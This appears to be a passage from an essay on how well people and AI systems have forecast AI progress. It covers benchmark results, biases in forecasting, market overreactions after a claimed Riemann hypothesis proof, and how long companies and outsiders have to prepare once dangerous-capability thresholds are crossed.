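AI may make it much easier to update forecasts often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi, a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If the comparison is right, AI matched superforecasters about two years before the median superforecaster expected it to surpass them, though matching them is a lower bar. These systems can also be badly wrong, as when Claude put the probability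 of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 0.05%.

Updating helps little when someone must act years ahead. A government that decides in 2026 how many specialists to train for 2029 must rely on its 2026 forecast, so it needs a good interval more than later corrections.

### Unreleased systems and unclear questions

Public scores show only what companies have chosen to release or announce, which may be months behind what they can do. Forecasters could therefore ask two questions about each ability, one about released systems and one about all systems, including unreleased ones. The October 2026 results came from an unreleased model, and a forecaster who had tested only public models could easily have missed that such results were near.

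Success rates for unreleased systems are hard to interpret when the company chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it attempted for the October release, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The model presumably had not got worse, so the difference probably comes from the choice of problems. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. A good forecasting question would fix the list of problems and the budget before anyone runs the model.

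Even after a model is released, it may be that nobody has run the relevant test on it. Epoch AI resolved the RE-Bench question with Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. So a forecaster may need to estimate separately when a system will have an ability, when somebody will demonstrate it, and when the demonstration will count. The last can depend on a rule unrelated to AI, such as the Clay Institute's two-year wait.

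Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measure it depends on is discontinued. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. A forecaster put the chance at 40%, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April 2025. A separate forecast of how persuasive models would become could still have been useful.

### Which forecasters did better

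AI experts have continued to outperform superforecasters on AI questions, as they did in the 2022 tournament. In Todd's ranking for the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts expected faster progress, and company leaders expected slightly more than occurred.

That lead did not guarantee a good forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average of the experts, the superforecasters and the public, but the best score reached 53% a year before the deadline. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

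Metaculus's record covers more questions but is older. The site's staff scored its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 about quantities or dates. They scored the second kind by averaging the Brier scores for every possible cutoff, so lower is again better.

| | Yes-or-no questions | Quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
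| Metaculus' weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to users with good records and then makes the result more confident. This helped on yes-or-no questions but made forecasts on other questions slightly worse. A staff member found that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions and that the added confidence made this worse. A forecaster worried about sudden jumps therefore has a reason to combine people's forecasts without making the result more confident.

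Adopting the most accurate group's views about the distant future would also be unsafe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. The groups still disagree widely about some questions due in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

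### Correcting too much

People who learn that forecasts have been too low may simply raise all of them. In its first forecast on MATH, the Hypermind crowd predicted 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, an error of 1.94 in log-odds. The table shows the effect of adding 1.94 to the log-odds of four later median forecasts.

| Forecast | Original | Corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, MATH in June 2023 | 73% | 95% | 69.6% |
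| Survey before o3, FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | about 10% | 44% | 40.7% |
| Survey after o3, the same question | about 50% | 87% | 40.7% |
| Todd, FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% | 77% | 94% by September |

The correction works very well for the forecasts made just before o3, and it improves Todd's. It makes the two forecasts made soon after a jump much worse, because they were already slightly too high. A fixed correction helps only forecasters who haven't yet accounted for the latest jump.

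A more dramatic example came in November 2026 from a real-money market on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, traders put the chance of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 at about 5%. Within a week of the proof, they put it above 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

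A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. To justify it by the proof alone, a trader would have to think the proof was 19 times as likely if someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. If the price should have been 15% before the proof, a factor of about 6 is enough. That is still large, since the two problems come from different fields and an AI system could solve one without being close to solving the other.

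The market also gave a 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, which was 37 days away. If the chance were the same every day, a 50% chance before 2028 would imply only about 6% for those 37 days. Mowshowitz thought 16% was too high and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. So traders may have raised the price for the nearest date too much and the later prices too little. The question was still open on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *K33* (2026), but that is little evidence about the forecast for 2028.

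Famous successes can mislead people about how often AI fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies seldom say how many problems their systems tried. Their own benchmark has 68 problems, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems tried all 68, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four solved none.

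Two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%, so the released model was not necessarily worse than the one behind the October results. But both sets of figures imply that AI systems usually failed at any given open problem they tried in the autumn of 2026. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that AI would solve dozens of open problems that year and still have been badly wrong about any particular one.

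### Thresholds and preparation times

Some safety plans require a company to have stronger protections in place when a model's dangerous abilities reach a level set in advance. If forecasts predict slower progress than occurs, the protections may not be ready.

At the end of 2024, OpenAI rated its models' ability to help with cyberattacks as "low" under its Preparedness Framework, whose levels were "low", "medium", "high" and "critical". The median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise to "medium" in 2025, and it did. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach "critical", according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). OpenAI revised the framework in between, so the levels may not be exactly the same. Even so, a company that needed two years to prepare for "critical" would have had to start while its models were still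 rated "low".

Outsiders had far less time, because OpenAI announced the finding only two days before it began to release the model. A hospital or bank that waited for such an announcement before strengthening its defences would have had almost no time. To act in time, it would have needed forecasts of unreleased systems.

Planners also shouldn't wait until the danger is near according to the median forecast, because that leaves them unprepared about half the time even if the forecast is unbiased. If preparing costs $10 million and being unprepared would cost $100 million, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%. If the forecasters' odds are usually a third of what they should be, planners should act when the forecast reaches about 4%.

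The 2022 forecasts of olympiad gold by July 2025 show that such a correction may still be too small. If gold had been the trigger for these planners, they would have acted on the experts' 8.6% only after correcting for the bias, and they would not have acted on the superforecasters' 2.3% even then.

A company can base its plan on regular tests instead of dates, but jumps are a problem here too. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50% on some test, and scores sometimes jump by 2.5 in log-odds. To be sure of a warning before the score passes 50%, the company would have to set its warning level at about 8%. It would then get many premature warnings, which staff might stop taking seriously. Testing models during training as well as before release would catch some jumps earlier and let the company set a higher warning level.

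Correcting too much also has drawbacks. A company that prepares for every danger has less to spend on the most likely ones, and people may ignore a second warning if the first was wrong. These drawbacks matter most for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as stopping a training run. Cheap preparations, such as writing an emergency plan or training extra security staff, are worth making even for much less likely dangers.
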